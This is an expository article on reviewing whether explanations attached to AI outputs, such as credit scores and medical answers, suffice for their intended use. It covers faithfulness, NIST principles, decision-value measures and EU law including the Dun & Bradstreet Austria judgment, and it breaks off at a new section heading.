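# Explainability review of AI outputs: when an explanation is sufficient for its intended use

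## What an explainability review examines

An explainability review checks whether the explanation supplied with an AI output supports the output's intended use. The output can be a score or classification from a predictive model, or an answer or summary from a language model. The explanation is whatever comes with the output to help a person understand or check it, such as figures for the factors that weighed most, links to sources, a confidence level, or a paragraph of reasons. The reviewer judges this material against the intended use, which covers the decision or task that the output serves, the person who performs it, and the consequences of error. For example, a page of model coefficients may be enough for a developer to find a bug but may not help a customer understand why the bank turned them down.

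"Explainability review" does not appear to be a standard term. The most likely place to find a definition is TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification from the international standards bodies that describes approaches to explainability in machine learning. Its 30 defined terms include "explainability" (the property of an AI system that lets a given audience understand the reasons for its behaviour) but not "explainability review". The closest match is a clause titled "Evaluation of the explainability component". *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines "explanation", "output" and "process" as its key terms but does not define a review.

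An explainability review combines practices from several fields. Independent checking comes from model governance. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *Beyond Explainability* (2018), validators review and approve the work of the people who own the data and build the model, and often have no connection with the project. The practice of asking who an explanation is for comes from data protection. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), distinguishes staff who use a system, people affected by its decisions, and auditors or external reviewers. Tests of whether an explanation is true to the model come from research on language processing.

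### Two examples

Two invented cases will serve as examples.

A bank's model estimates a 0.23 probability that a loan applicant will default. The bank refuses anyone above 0.15, so it sends her a refusal letter. She wants to know whether to contest the decision or change something and apply again.

In the other case, a general practitioner asks a language model whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, can take ibuprofen for back pain. The model answers that the patient should avoid ibuprofen because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, suggests paracetamol, and links to a prescribing guideline and a study. The doctor has to choose a painkiller within minutes, and a wrong answer could put the patient in hospital.

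| What may come with the output | Credit refusal | Medical answer | Question it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Starting from 0.10: card balances +0.09, short credit history +0.06, income −0.02 | A heat map over the words of the question and the retrieved passages | Which parts of the input moved the output, and by how much? |
| Source references | Entries in the credit file; the lending rule that sets the cut-off | Links to the guideline and the study | Where can a reader check this? |
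| Confidence statement | A range of 0.17 to 0.30 | "90% confident" | How far can a reader rely on it? |
| Counterfactual note | With card balances at 30% of the limit, the score would have been below 0.15 | Without the warfarin, the answer would have allowed a short course | What change to the input would have changed the output? |
| Written rationale | "High card balances and a short credit history" | A paragraph on how the two drugs affect bleeding | What reasons can someone give for the output? |

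A feature attribution is a set of numbers that divides a model's output among its input features. For example, an attribution can start from a baseline of 0.10, the score of an average applicant, and add each feature's contribution to reach the model's output of 0.23.

According to the ICO, the applicant can use reasons to challenge a decision or to change her behaviour for a better result next time. The counterfactual note helps most with the second. To challenge the decision, she also needs to know which data the bank used and whom to ask for a human review. The ICO treats these as separate types of explanation, "data" and "responsibility". The table doesn't include the name of a person to write to, so a letter with all five items could still leave her unable to contest the refusal.

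### One output or the whole model

Everything in the table concerns a single output. An explanation of this kind is local, while a global explanation describes how the model makes predictions in general. In a logistic regression, a simple statistical model common in credit scoring, both come from the coefficients. The coefficients explain the model globally because they apply to every applicant. Multiplying them by one applicant's values explains her score. The most important factor can differ between the two explanations. For example, card balances may matter most across the bank's customers, while a short credit history is the main reason this application is declined.

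Whether a person needs a local or a global explanation depends on their role and on timing. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the people affected by a prediction, such as mortgage applicants and patients, from expert users such as clinicians and from regulators. It also distinguishes explanations given before, during and after a prediction. A refused mortgage applicant needs a local explanation after the decision. A regulator deciding whether to let the bank use the model needs a global explanation beforehand, because a single refusal letter cannot show how the model treats applicants from different postcodes.

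A review also examines where the explanation comes from. Some models are readable by construction. A person can follow a short decision tree from top to bottom, so the model is its own explanation. For other models, somebody adds an explanation afterwards, usually with separate software that queries the model and summarises how it responds. ISO/IEC observe that a structure of millions of parameters does not usually count as intelligible, which rules out reading a large language model directly. The bank, however, could use either a readable model or one that is explained afterwards. Sources disagree about whether readable models sacrifice accuracy. Phillips and colleagues cite some that assert such a trade-off, as well as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that it holds in general and would keep opaque models out of high-stakes decisions unless no readable model can match them.

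Explanations added afterwards risk misrepresenting the model they summarise. In one demonstration that Phillips and colleagues describe, researchers hid an opaque model's unfairness by producing readable models that approximated it but were much fairer. Models that are meant to be readable without a separate explanation need checking too. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call inherent interpretability "a claim until proven otherwise". Their example is attention, a mechanism in language models that assigns weights to words. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view.

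### Faithful and plausible

Both cases raise a concern about faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg show how easily an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Their example is an extra component, trained on explanations that people have written, that generates a text for each of the model's decisions. The texts will sound like human reasons, but nothing guarantees that they describe the model's computation. In the medical example, the paragraph about bleeding could be sound pharmacology, and the doctor could agree with every word, even if none of it shaped the answer.

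Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning by reading it closely. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so they rate its plausibility instead. Better decisions by users do not prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their results improve even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

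An explanation citing factors that played no part in a loan applicant's score might still be good enough for a loan officer who only wants a warning when scores are shaky. It would be worthless to the applicant, because she would contest those factors or try to fix them. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who reads a prediction of reoffending and assumes the attached explanation describes the model's reasoning. In that case, they write, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome.

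ISO/IEC are more permissive. They allow an explanation for an end user to favour what the person can understand and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. They also count two different things as explanations: a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, and a justification, which gives sufficient grounds for the decision whether or not they affected it. A justification can therefore be true and relevant but unfaithful. The permissive view is reasonable for choosing which actual causes to emphasise. For example, the bank may tell the applicant about her card balances, which she can pay down, and say less about the age of her accounts, which she cannot change, provided the balances affected her score.

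An organisation that writes explanations also has an interest in how readers take them. A bank, for example, saves money when nobody disputes its refusal letter. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) argues that explainers have an incentive to be plausible, sometimes in order to persuade, and concludes that pursuing plausibility in AI explanations is an ethical issue.

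How, then, can anyone test faithfulness? Jacovi and Goldberg find three assumptions beneath the methods in use, each of which yields a test:

- Models that make the same predictions reason in the same way. Two credit models that agree on every applicant should therefore receive the same explanations. Researchers have trained models that mimic another model's decisions and yield different explanations, which counts against the method.
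- Similar inputs with similar outputs involve similar reasoning. If two applicants differ by a few pounds of income and get the same score, their reasons should match.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Erasing the supposedly important parts should then change the output. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse this assumption, and credit data shows why: the effect of a high balance may well depend on the length of the credit history.

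No explanation method is likely to be faithful for every input. Explanations simplify, so a determined critic can always find an input where the explanation departs from what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for a graded standard, under which an explanation can be faithful enough for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. For the bank, inputs near the cut-off need the most testing. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available measures rest on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models. A reviewer who reports that an explanation is faithful should therefore name the test used.

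Human explanations can be unreliable too. Phillips and colleagues review experiments on "choice blindness", in which people give reasons for choices they never made. A loan officer's explanation of why she refused a loan might be no more reliable than the software's.

### NIST's four principles

In the NIST report, Phillips and colleagues propose four principles for systems meant to be explainable: explanation, meaningful, explanation accuracy and knowledge limits.

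The explanation principle requires only that the system supply some evidence, support or reasoning for its output or process. It sets no standard of quality, so one line in the refusal letter satisfies it, as does a single link under the medical answer, even if the link goes to the wrong page.

An explanation is meaningful if its intended recipient understands it, so the same text can be sufficient for one reader and not for another. The bank's validator can use the attributions as they are, but the applicant probably needs the counterfactual note. Similarly, the doctor may understand a hazard ratio from the study that would confuse the patient. One test in the report is simulation, in which people receive the explanation and try to predict what the system would do with a changed input. If the applicant cannot say what would happen to her score after she paid off half her balances, the letter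 has not told her much. More detail does not always help. In one experiment that the report cites, people predicted a model's outputs better when they saw less of its workings, perhaps because the fuller display overloaded them. The report also says that, to its authors' knowledge, two-way explanation, in which person and machine question each other, did not yet exist. This is now out of date, because the doctor can ask the language model why it gave an answer, although each reply is another output to check.

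NIST's counterpart to faithfulness is explanation accuracy, which requires an explanation to correctly reflect the reason for the output or the system's process. For the credit score, a reviewer can reset the card balances to the baseline value, run the model again and see whether the score drops. For the medical answer, the reviewer can remove the guideline from the material the model retrieved and repeat the question. If the answer is identical, the reviewer may suspect that the linked guideline did not influence it. An accurate explanation can still be brief. Phillips and colleagues discuss the weather alert "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", which rightly omits why the forecasters issued the warning because people have to move quickly. Someone debugging the forecasting software would need more detail.

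Under the knowledge limits principle, a system should answer only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when its confidence in the output is high enough. The report's example is a bird classifier that receives a picture of an apple, or of a bird too blurred to identify. A credit model built on domestic credit histories would be outside its design conditions if the applicant arrived from abroad last month, and too uncertain if the score's range, say 0.11 to 0.30, straddled the cut-off. In the medical case, the guideline might cover only adults while the patient is twelve. Phillips and colleagues found little work on evaluating this principle and left its evaluation out of their report, so a reviewer may have to collect out-of-scope cases and check whether the system declines them.

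### Four questions to keep apart

An explanation can be clear and faithful even when the output is wrong. Phillips and colleagues distinguish explanation accuracy from decision accuracy, and their principles address decision accuracy only indirectly, through knowledge limits. A review must therefore answer four questions separately: whether the person who will use the explanation can understand it, whether the explanation is faithful, whether the output is correct, and whether that person is permitted to act on the output.

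The clarity of an explanation, its faithfulness to the model, and the correctness of the output can vary independently. Suppose the credit file lists a card debt that belongs to somebody else with the same name. The letter is clear and the attribution is faithful, since the model did respond to those balances, but the score is wrong. In this case the faithful explanation is valuable because it leads the applicant to the error. Or suppose the medical answer is right and the rationale is pharmacologically sound, but the model would have given the same answer whatever the guideline said. The doctor gets the right painkiller, but the rationale doesn't help the doctor predict when the model will be wrong.

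A review needs separate evidence that outputs are correct. In *Beyond Explainability*, Ken-Dror Feldman and Benoliel (2025) argue that regulators should give a central role to validation, which means checking that outputs are reliable, consistent and robust. They consider it more practical than explainability in high-stakes settings. They have a point about correctness, since a model's record over thousands of loans is better evidence of its accuracy than any letter to an applicant. But an applicant cannot learn from that record that the debt in her file is not hers.

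A good explanation of an output may still not justify acting on it. McDermid and colleagues point out that explanation methods describe how a model produced a prediction but do not supply good reasons for acting on it; those have to come from the people who chose the data and trained the model. An attribution can show that card balances raised the score by 0.09, but the bank has to decide in its lending policy, within whatever the law requires, whether balances should count for that much. Likewise, the doctor may have a clear, faithful and correct answer about ibuprofen and still need to check the patient's kidney function before prescribing anything.

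## How to decide whether an explanation is sufficient for a use

An explanation can be sufficient for one person's decision and useless for another's. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini, 2025) cites an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. The explanation "snow" is very useful to a developer because it shows that the model has picked up the wrong cue, but it gives a user little reason to believe that the animal in the picture is a wolf.

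The consequences of an error matter as much as who the reader is. A student revising pharmacology may need only the paragraph on warfarin and ibuprofen, since a mistake would lose them an exam mark. The doctor with a patient in the room needs to see the guideline's exact wording. Whether an explanation is sufficient therefore depends on all three parts of its intended use: the person, the decision and the consequences of an error.

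### What an explanation is worth to a decision

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) values an explanation by how much it improves decisions. The method starts from a description of the decision: the actions open to the person, the facts the person is unsure of, how likely those facts are beforehand, and a score for every combination of action and fact. In the paper's example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. Ordering one scores 1 if it finds disease and 0 if it doesn't, and not ordering one scores a fixed amount in between. If that amount is 0.5, she should order the biopsy whenever disease is more likely than not.

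They then define three quantities. In the table, R is the average score of an ideal reasoner who has only the information in brackets and draws every correct conclusion from it. B is the average score of real people.

| Quantity | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical value | R(case) − R(prior odds only) | The most that anyone could gain by telling one case from another |
| Human-complementary value | R(case) − R(people's unaided decisions) | The part of that gain which people miss on their own |
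| Behavioural value | B(with explanation) − B(without it) | What people in fact gain from the explanation |

The behavioural value is measured by comparing two groups that both see the case and the model's output, when only one group also sees the explanation. Any difference between the groups is therefore due to the explanation. Some experiments don't isolate the explanation in this way. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) criticises a study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerous drops in blood oxygen, because it compared anaesthetists who had an explained model with anaesthetists who had no model. The system helped, but we can't tell from this comparison whether the explanations did.

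The theoretical value is the same for every explanation method because it depends only on the decision. Guo and colleagues built the biopsy example from hospital records and chest X-rays. Its theoretical value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score available from the prior odds. If the value had been close to zero, testing explanations for that decision would have had little point.

An ideal reasoner provably gains nothing from most explanations. If software computes an explanation from the model's input and output, and the reader already has both, the explanation contains no new information. It can help only because people overlook things, run out of time or misjudge probabilities. The proof assumes that the reader has the input, but readers often don't. For example, a loan applicant may never have seen the figures that the bank took from her credit file, so she learns something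 new from a letter that lists them. People can also have information that the model lacks, as when a doctor sees that a patient is pale and short of breath. Guo and colleagues check for such private knowledge by adding people's decisions to the case data. If this raises the ideal reasoner's score, people knew something that was missing from the data.

#### Two experiments, analysed again

Guo and colleagues applied these measures to two published experiments, with accuracy as the score.

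In the deception experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They saw the model's prediction with either two similar reviews, a heat map of influential words, or a heat map of random words. The heat map of influential words raised accuracy by 0.10 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.13), and the similar reviews raised it by 0.08 (0.04 to 0.11).

In the sentiment experiment, participants judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive. The four types of explanation highlighted words supporting the model's preferred label, words for both labels, an adaptive mixture of the two, or words chosen by experts. None of them helped much, changing accuracy by 0.00 to 0.01 for books and by −0.02 to 0.00 for beer.

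The results differ because people are bad at spotting fake reviews but can easily see whether a beer review is favourable. Unaided decisions about fake reviews captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, which left plenty for an explanation to add. In the beer reviews, the highlighted words added almost no information that participants had not already used. Guo and colleagues say that their framework would have predicted the failure of the beer-review explanations before the study began. They may be right, but they already knew the result and there were only two experiments, so a forecast made ahead of a new study would be more convincing.

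The random heat map result is the strongest reason not to treat decision value as a sign of quality. Random highlighting carries no information about the model, yet it raised accuracy by 0.07 (0.03 to 0.10), an interval that overlaps heavily with the real heat map's. Maybe any highlighting made participants more willing to follow a prediction that was better than their own guess. Whatever the cause, the result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's warning that better decisions do not prove an explanation faithful.

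### When accuracy rises and the result gets worse

Accuracy weights all mistakes equally, but most organisations consider some mistakes worse than others. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and a reviewer can accept or override each output. Without an explanation, she catches 25% of the model's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct outputs. With an explanation, she catches 20% and wrongly overrides 1%. The explanation raises the accuracy of the final decisions from 81% to 83.2%. But if a missed error is ten times as harmful as a wrong override, the explanation also increases total harm by about 4%, because she misses more errors.

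| Per 1,000 cases | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model errors caught | 50 of 200 | 40 of 200 |
| Model errors missed | 150 | 160 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overridden | 40 of 800 | 8 of 800 |
| Right final decisions | 810 (81%) | 832 (83.2%) |
| Total loss | 1,540 | 1,608 |

Accuracy goes up by 2.2 percentage points, and the expected loss goes up too, from 1.54 to 1.608 per case:

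- without the explanation: (0.15 × 10) + (0.04 × 1) = 1.54
- with the explanation: (0.16 × 10) + (0.008 × 1) = 1.608

The explanation has made the reviewer more willing to accept whatever the model produces. She makes 32 fewer wrong overrides but misses 10 more errors, so the explanation helps overall only if a missed error does less than 3.2 times as much harm as a wrong override. It might be worth having in a tool that sorts customer emails, but it would probably do more harm than good in one that screens X-rays.

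A bigger problem with this arrangement is that both columns have a higher loss than overriding every output without reading it. Comparing the columns with each other doesn't show this. A reviewer who did that would catch all 200 errors but wrongly override 800 correct outputs, for a loss of 0.80 per case, about half the loss in either column. Guo and colleagues include the score from the prior odds in their framework partly because, when people do worse than that score, telling them how often the model is wrong may help more than explaining its outputs.

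Amarasinghe and colleagues found something similar with professional fraud analysts at an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk transactions and rejects high-risk ones, and the analysts review the rest. Researchers had earlier attributed a statistically significant rise in accuracy to explanations in the same setting, but their experiment used data resampled so that half the transactions were fraudulent, and it did not account for how much money each transaction involved.

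The new study used the real fraud rate of 15%. Analysts could escalate a doubtful transaction to a senior colleague, as they do at work, and some of them saw random or irrelevant explanations as a control. In place of accuracy, Amarasinghe and colleagues measured "percent dollar regret", the revenue lost through wrong decisions as a share of what perfect decisions would have earned. For a transaction of value *v*, the two mistakes cost:

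- blocking a legitimate sale: (β + δλ) × *v*, where β is the chance of losing the sale, δ the chance of losing the customer's future business, and λ the worth of that business as a multiple of the sale
- approving a fraud: α × *v*, where α covers the lost goods, the card processor's surcharge and the risk of attracting more fraud

On this measure they found no evidence that any of the three explanation methods added value. The two studies differ in several ways, so the contrast does not establish that the cost measure alone changed the result. It does show that a gain in accuracy on a balanced sample is weak evidence that an explanation helps people do the actual job.

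### The narrower technical meaning of "sufficient"

Computer scientists also use "sufficient" in a sense that doesn't depend on who uses the explanation or what is at stake. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) calls an explanation sufficient if other inputs that share it receive the same output. Suppose a model labels a landscape photograph "savannah" and the explanation is "contains a zebra". The explanation is sufficient if the model labels every photograph containing a zebra "savannah", including those for which it would have given a different explanation, such as "contains a baobab tree".

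Sufficiency in this sense is a matter of degree. For an input *x* with output *f*(*x*), it is the probability

Pr[*f*(*x′*) = *f*(*x*)],

where *x′* is a random input to which the explanation of *x* also applies. Say the refusal letter gives the reason as "card balances above 80% of the limit", and the model refuses 700 of every 1,000 applicants with balances that high. The explanation's sufficiency is 0.7. An applicant who took it for a rule would be wrong about three people in ten.

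The figure depends on which inputs occur in practice. Dasgupta and colleagues point out that an explanation of an animal recogniser can safely ignore marsupials in North America but not in Australia. Similarly, a bank that starts lending to students cannot assume that the 0.7 still holds.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) defines a sufficient reason more strictly, as a set of features that guarantees the prediction whatever values the other features take. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) allows a weaker version, in which the prediction only has to hold with at least a chosen probability. Researchers usually assume that smaller sets are more useful, which seems right when the explanation goes in a letter to a customer.

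Sometimes no explanation can meet the strict standard. In *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations*, Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues (2026) study explanations that pick out part of the input, such as a phrase from a text. They prove that fully sufficient explanations exist for a task only if no complete input is contained in another input with a different label. For example, the review "great" is positive but "not great" is negative, so "great" cannot guarantee a positive label even when it is the entire review. Nine of the ten datasets they examined contain such cases. In one sentiment dataset they make up 21% of the entries, partly because the dataset lists sentence fragments alongside the full sentences.

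This problem does not arise with credit data, because every applicant has the same fields and no application contains another. A sufficient explanation always exists, but the shortest one may be the whole application.

A common shortcut is to delete everything outside the explanation and check whether the prediction stays the same. Weinbauer and colleagues show that this test can be uninformative. For example, if a filter blocks any message containing a forbidden word, deleting words from an allowed message will never get it blocked. Any fragment of the message, or even no text at all, therefore passes the test as an "explanation" of why the filter allowed it.

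An explanation can be sufficient in the technical sense but not for its intended use, or the reverse. The whole credit file is technically sufficient but useless as a letter. The random heat map contained no information about the model, yet it improved decisions. A reviewer needs the technical measure mainly when the user will apply the explanation to other cases, as a loan officer does when she tells the next customer that balances above 80% mean a refusal.

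### The assessment framework for medical devices

A more practical scheme comes from four researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration. Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Explainability*, propose four criteria for the explanations that accompany AI-enabled medical devices, along with a card for reporting the results:

- Consistency: similar inputs should receive similar explanations. A heat map should not jump to another part of the breast because the patient moved slightly.
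- Plausibility: the explanation should agree with expert knowledge, for example by highlighting the area that a radiologist has marked as a lesion. This is narrower than being convincing to a reader.
- Fidelity: the explanation should be faithful to the model.
- Usefulness: the explanation should help clinicians do the task better or faster.

The researchers tested the first three criteria (consistency, plausibility and fidelity) on two heat-map methods, Eigen CAM and Ablation CAM, using 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion in a known position. To test consistency, they varied the radiation dose and rotated the images. The heat maps changed noticeably even where the model's accuracy held steady. To test plausibility, they measured the overlap between the highlighted area and the lesion. To test fidelity, they scrambled the model's parameters and removed the highlighted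 area from the image. Ablation CAM did better on both plausibility and fidelity. They did not test usefulness, so the case study does not show whether either heat map would help a radiologist.

The tests are in this order mostly because of cost. A developer can check consistency, plausibility and fidelity on existing data, but checking usefulness requires a study with medical professionals, whose time is expensive. Lago and colleagues therefore include an explanation in the human study only if it passes the other three tests. Consistency comes first because the later tests can't reliably measure an explanation that changes at random.

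Putting plausibility ahead of fidelity is harder to defend. Lago and colleagues themselves describe a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by reading patient information in the background of the image. A faithful heat map would highlight the background and be rejected as implausible before its fidelity was tested, even though it had revealed that the device is unsafe. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) make the general point in *Unifying VXAI* that people cannot tell from a strange-looking explanation alone whether the model or the explanation method is at fault. An implausible explanation should therefore prompt an investigation of the model rather than simply be disqualified.

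The framework also sets no pass marks. Each application has to choose and justify its own, and there is no standard to borrow them from. Dembinsky and colleagues reviewed 362 publications on the automatic evaluation of explanations, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and reported no consensus on which to use. The loss calculation offers one way to set a pass mark, at least for usefulness, because it bases the mark on the loss that mistakes cause.

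### Do people have a claim to reasons anyway?

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant credit, the refusal is final, and she will never apply for credit again. An explanation can't improve her decisions, so it has no decision value to her. Many people would say the bank still owes her reasons.

*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) lists several purposes that reasons serve in law besides improving decisions. Giving reasons respects the autonomy of the person who receives them, matters to the decision-maker's own sense of judgement, and makes decisions easier to accept.

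In *The right to explanation*, Vredenburgh bases this right on an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to put one's case to decision-makers and to adjust one's conduct to their rules. Decision theory covers part of this, since contesting a loan refusal is a decision that an evaluator could score, provided that the applicant rather than the loan officer counts as the decision-maker. It does not cover the idea that the applicant has a claim to reasons even if they change nothing she does.

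*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that institutions that exercise power also owe explanations to the political community, which can receive them through its representatives. Explaining decisions to representatives would address the worry that individuals who know the rules will game them. The community needs to know what rationale the institution gave, whether it treated like cases alike, and whether the people who decided had the authority to do so. Feature attributions for one applicant would not provide any of this information.

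Other philosophers reject the premise that people have a right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* argues that no such right exists in most cases and for most kinds of explanation.

*Not All Explanations Are Sought* (2026) raises a different objection, from psychology, that people judge explanations by how they will feel and what they will understand, as well as by what they can do with them. A patient may prefer not to learn which of her results led to the model's warning. The paper proposes experiments on how these motives interact but reports no results yet, so it gives a reviewer little to measure.

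These objections are good reasons not to make decision value the only test, but it should still count, because the losses in the worked example may fall on patients or customers who never see the explanation. An organisation can often address both concerns by treating each audience separately. If an explanation makes the bank's reviewer defer too much to the AI, the bank can withhold it from her until she has recorded her own judgement and still send it to the applicant afterwards.

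### The order of a review

A reviewer starts by describing the use in enough detail to test the explanation against it, including who makes the decision, what they are deciding and what harm a mistake could cause. An example is "A general practitioner chooses a painkiller for a patient on warfarin, within minutes, and a mistake could cause a serious bleed." "Clinical decision support" is too vague to test.

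Next, the reviewer lists the inferences that the user will draw from the explanation and what the user will do as a result. Users are the best source for this list. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) reports a study with 14 participants in medicine and education on the actions people take when they use explanations, intended to help developers state which action each piece of information should lead to. With so few participants, its findings are a starting point for other settings. In the warfarin case the list might look like this:

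| What the doctor will infer | How to test it |
|---|---|
| The guideline advises against ibuprofen for this patient | Open the link, read the passage, and check that it covers patients on warfarin |
| The answer depends on the warfarin | Remove warfarin from the question and ask again |
| Nine in ten answers like this one are right | Compare stated confidence with a record of checked answers |
| The reasons given are the reasons for the answer | Change the facts that the rationale relies on and see whether the answer changes |

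The reviewer then tests each inference separately, because a working link, for example, doesn't show that the confidence figure is accurate. The reviewer starts with the checks that take the least effort, as Lago and colleagues recommend. If the explanation passes, the reviewer compares users who have it with users who have only the output, on realistic cases, and weights their mistakes by how serious they are. A third group with random explanations is worth adding because it shows whether the explanation's content affects the users' results.

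The verdict applies only to the use under review. The reviewer accepts the use if the inferences hold and the expected loss is both tolerable and lower than it would be without the model. If only some of the inferences hold, the reviewer restricts the use. For instance, doctors might use the answer to find the right page of the guideline but prescribe from the guideline itself. The confidence figure would be hidden because nobody has checked it. If the linked guideline doesn't cover patients on warfarin, the reviewer refuses the use, even if the paragraph on bleeding is well written.

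## What the law requires of an explanation

Laws require explanations for different purposes, so an explanation can satisfy one law and fall short of another. A borrower who is refused a loan needs enough information to dispute the refusal, whereas a doctor needs enough to judge a recommendation for herself.

The table compares six rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Its "high-risk" systems include those used for purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, and some products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

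| Rule | Who receives the explanation | What it should let them do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to a solely automated decision | Give their view and contest the decision | Since 2018 |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A consumer whose credit check involved automated processing | Understand the assessment, respond to it and ask for a review | From 20 November 2026 |
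| AI Act, Article 86 | A person harmed by a decision based on an Annex III system | Understand the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation using a high-risk system | Interpret the output and use it properly | From 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| US Regulation B | A refused credit applicant | Learn the main reasons for the refusal | In force |
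| US medical-software test | A health professional | Review the basis of a recommendation independently | In force |

### The Dun & Bradstreet case

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, identified as CK, wanted to know how the company had reached its result. Her case went to the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what the GDPR entitles her to.

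CK had first gone to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic of its assessment. The company challenged the order, claiming that a trade secret meant it did not have to disclose anything more. It had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this information did not let her understand how the company had arrived at the score.

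That ruling was final, but CK still received nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had sent her no new information since the ruling. CK went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court now had to work out exactly what the company should hand over. It appointed an expert, who listed:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as her date of birth, address and sex
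- the mathematical formula
- the value that the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted CK to see a list of scores the company had produced with the same calculation rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the explanation. The Vienna court had good reason to want this check, because the information sent to CK suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the refusal rested on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month.

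### What counts as meaningful information

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. Lawyers had long disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, because the GDPR uses the word "explanation" only in its preamble, which is not binding. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) describes the dispute and notes that France and Hungary had written such a right into national law. The CJEU settled the question by holding that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of both how the mechanism works and the result it reached about them.

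The judges based their interpretation of this right partly on the GDPR's official translations. The Dutch and Portuguese versions of "meaningful" stress that the information is useful, the Spanish and Polish that it is important, and the German and English that it is intelligible or valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so the information should have all of these qualities. They gave most weight to the purpose of the right, which is to let people exercise their rights to express a view on the decision and to contest it, because people can't do either effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision.

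The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" means that the explanation must be faithful to the process used. Dun & Bradstreet's statement about equal weighting was easy to understand, but it did not account for the refusal. The CJEU held that CK was entitled to see the credit profile the operator had relied on. If that profile differed from the result the company had sent her, the company also had to explain the difference.

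The CJEU ruled that neither a bare mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. However complex its model, a company must describe the process well enough for the person affected to understand which of their data it used. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", but the release is not binding.

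According to the CJEU, the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. Such an explanation resembles the counterfactual note in the loan example. The judgment permits the Vienna court to accept this kind of explanation but doesn't require it to, so a counterfactual note may not always be sufficient. The loan applicant has a right to know which data the bank used, and a note about card balances alone would leave out the length of her credit history, which the bank also used. A cautious bank would list the data as well as the change.

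The explanation of the logic need not prove that each entry in the applicant's file is correct. She can check the entries separately under the general right of access in Article 15, which entitles her to a copy of her personal data. With that copy, she can find out whether her file contains somebody else's debt, for example.

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy to avoid saying more. The CJEU left room for this defence but did not let the company decide whether it applies. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, which would probably include the comparison scores on the expert's list.

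As a rule, Austrian law denied people access to their data whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The judges held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because the right of access must be weighed against the protection of trade secrets case by case, and a national law cannot fix the result in advance. Protecting a secret may limit the information a person receives, but it must not result in a refusal to provide any information.

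This arrangement partly solves CK's practical problem. She could not tell from the company's letter whether its account of equal weighting was true, but an authority that has the formula could check the account against it. However, the judgment is about how much CK may see, and it does not set out a procedure for testing whether an explanation is faithful. A company could prepare for such a check by keeping a fuller technical explanation that agrees with the short one it sends to customers.

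The CJEU interprets EU law but does not decide the dispute, so it left the Vienna court to determine exactly what Dun & Bradstreet must send. Courts elsewhere in the EU must also follow the CJEU's interpretation.

### When a person makes the final decision

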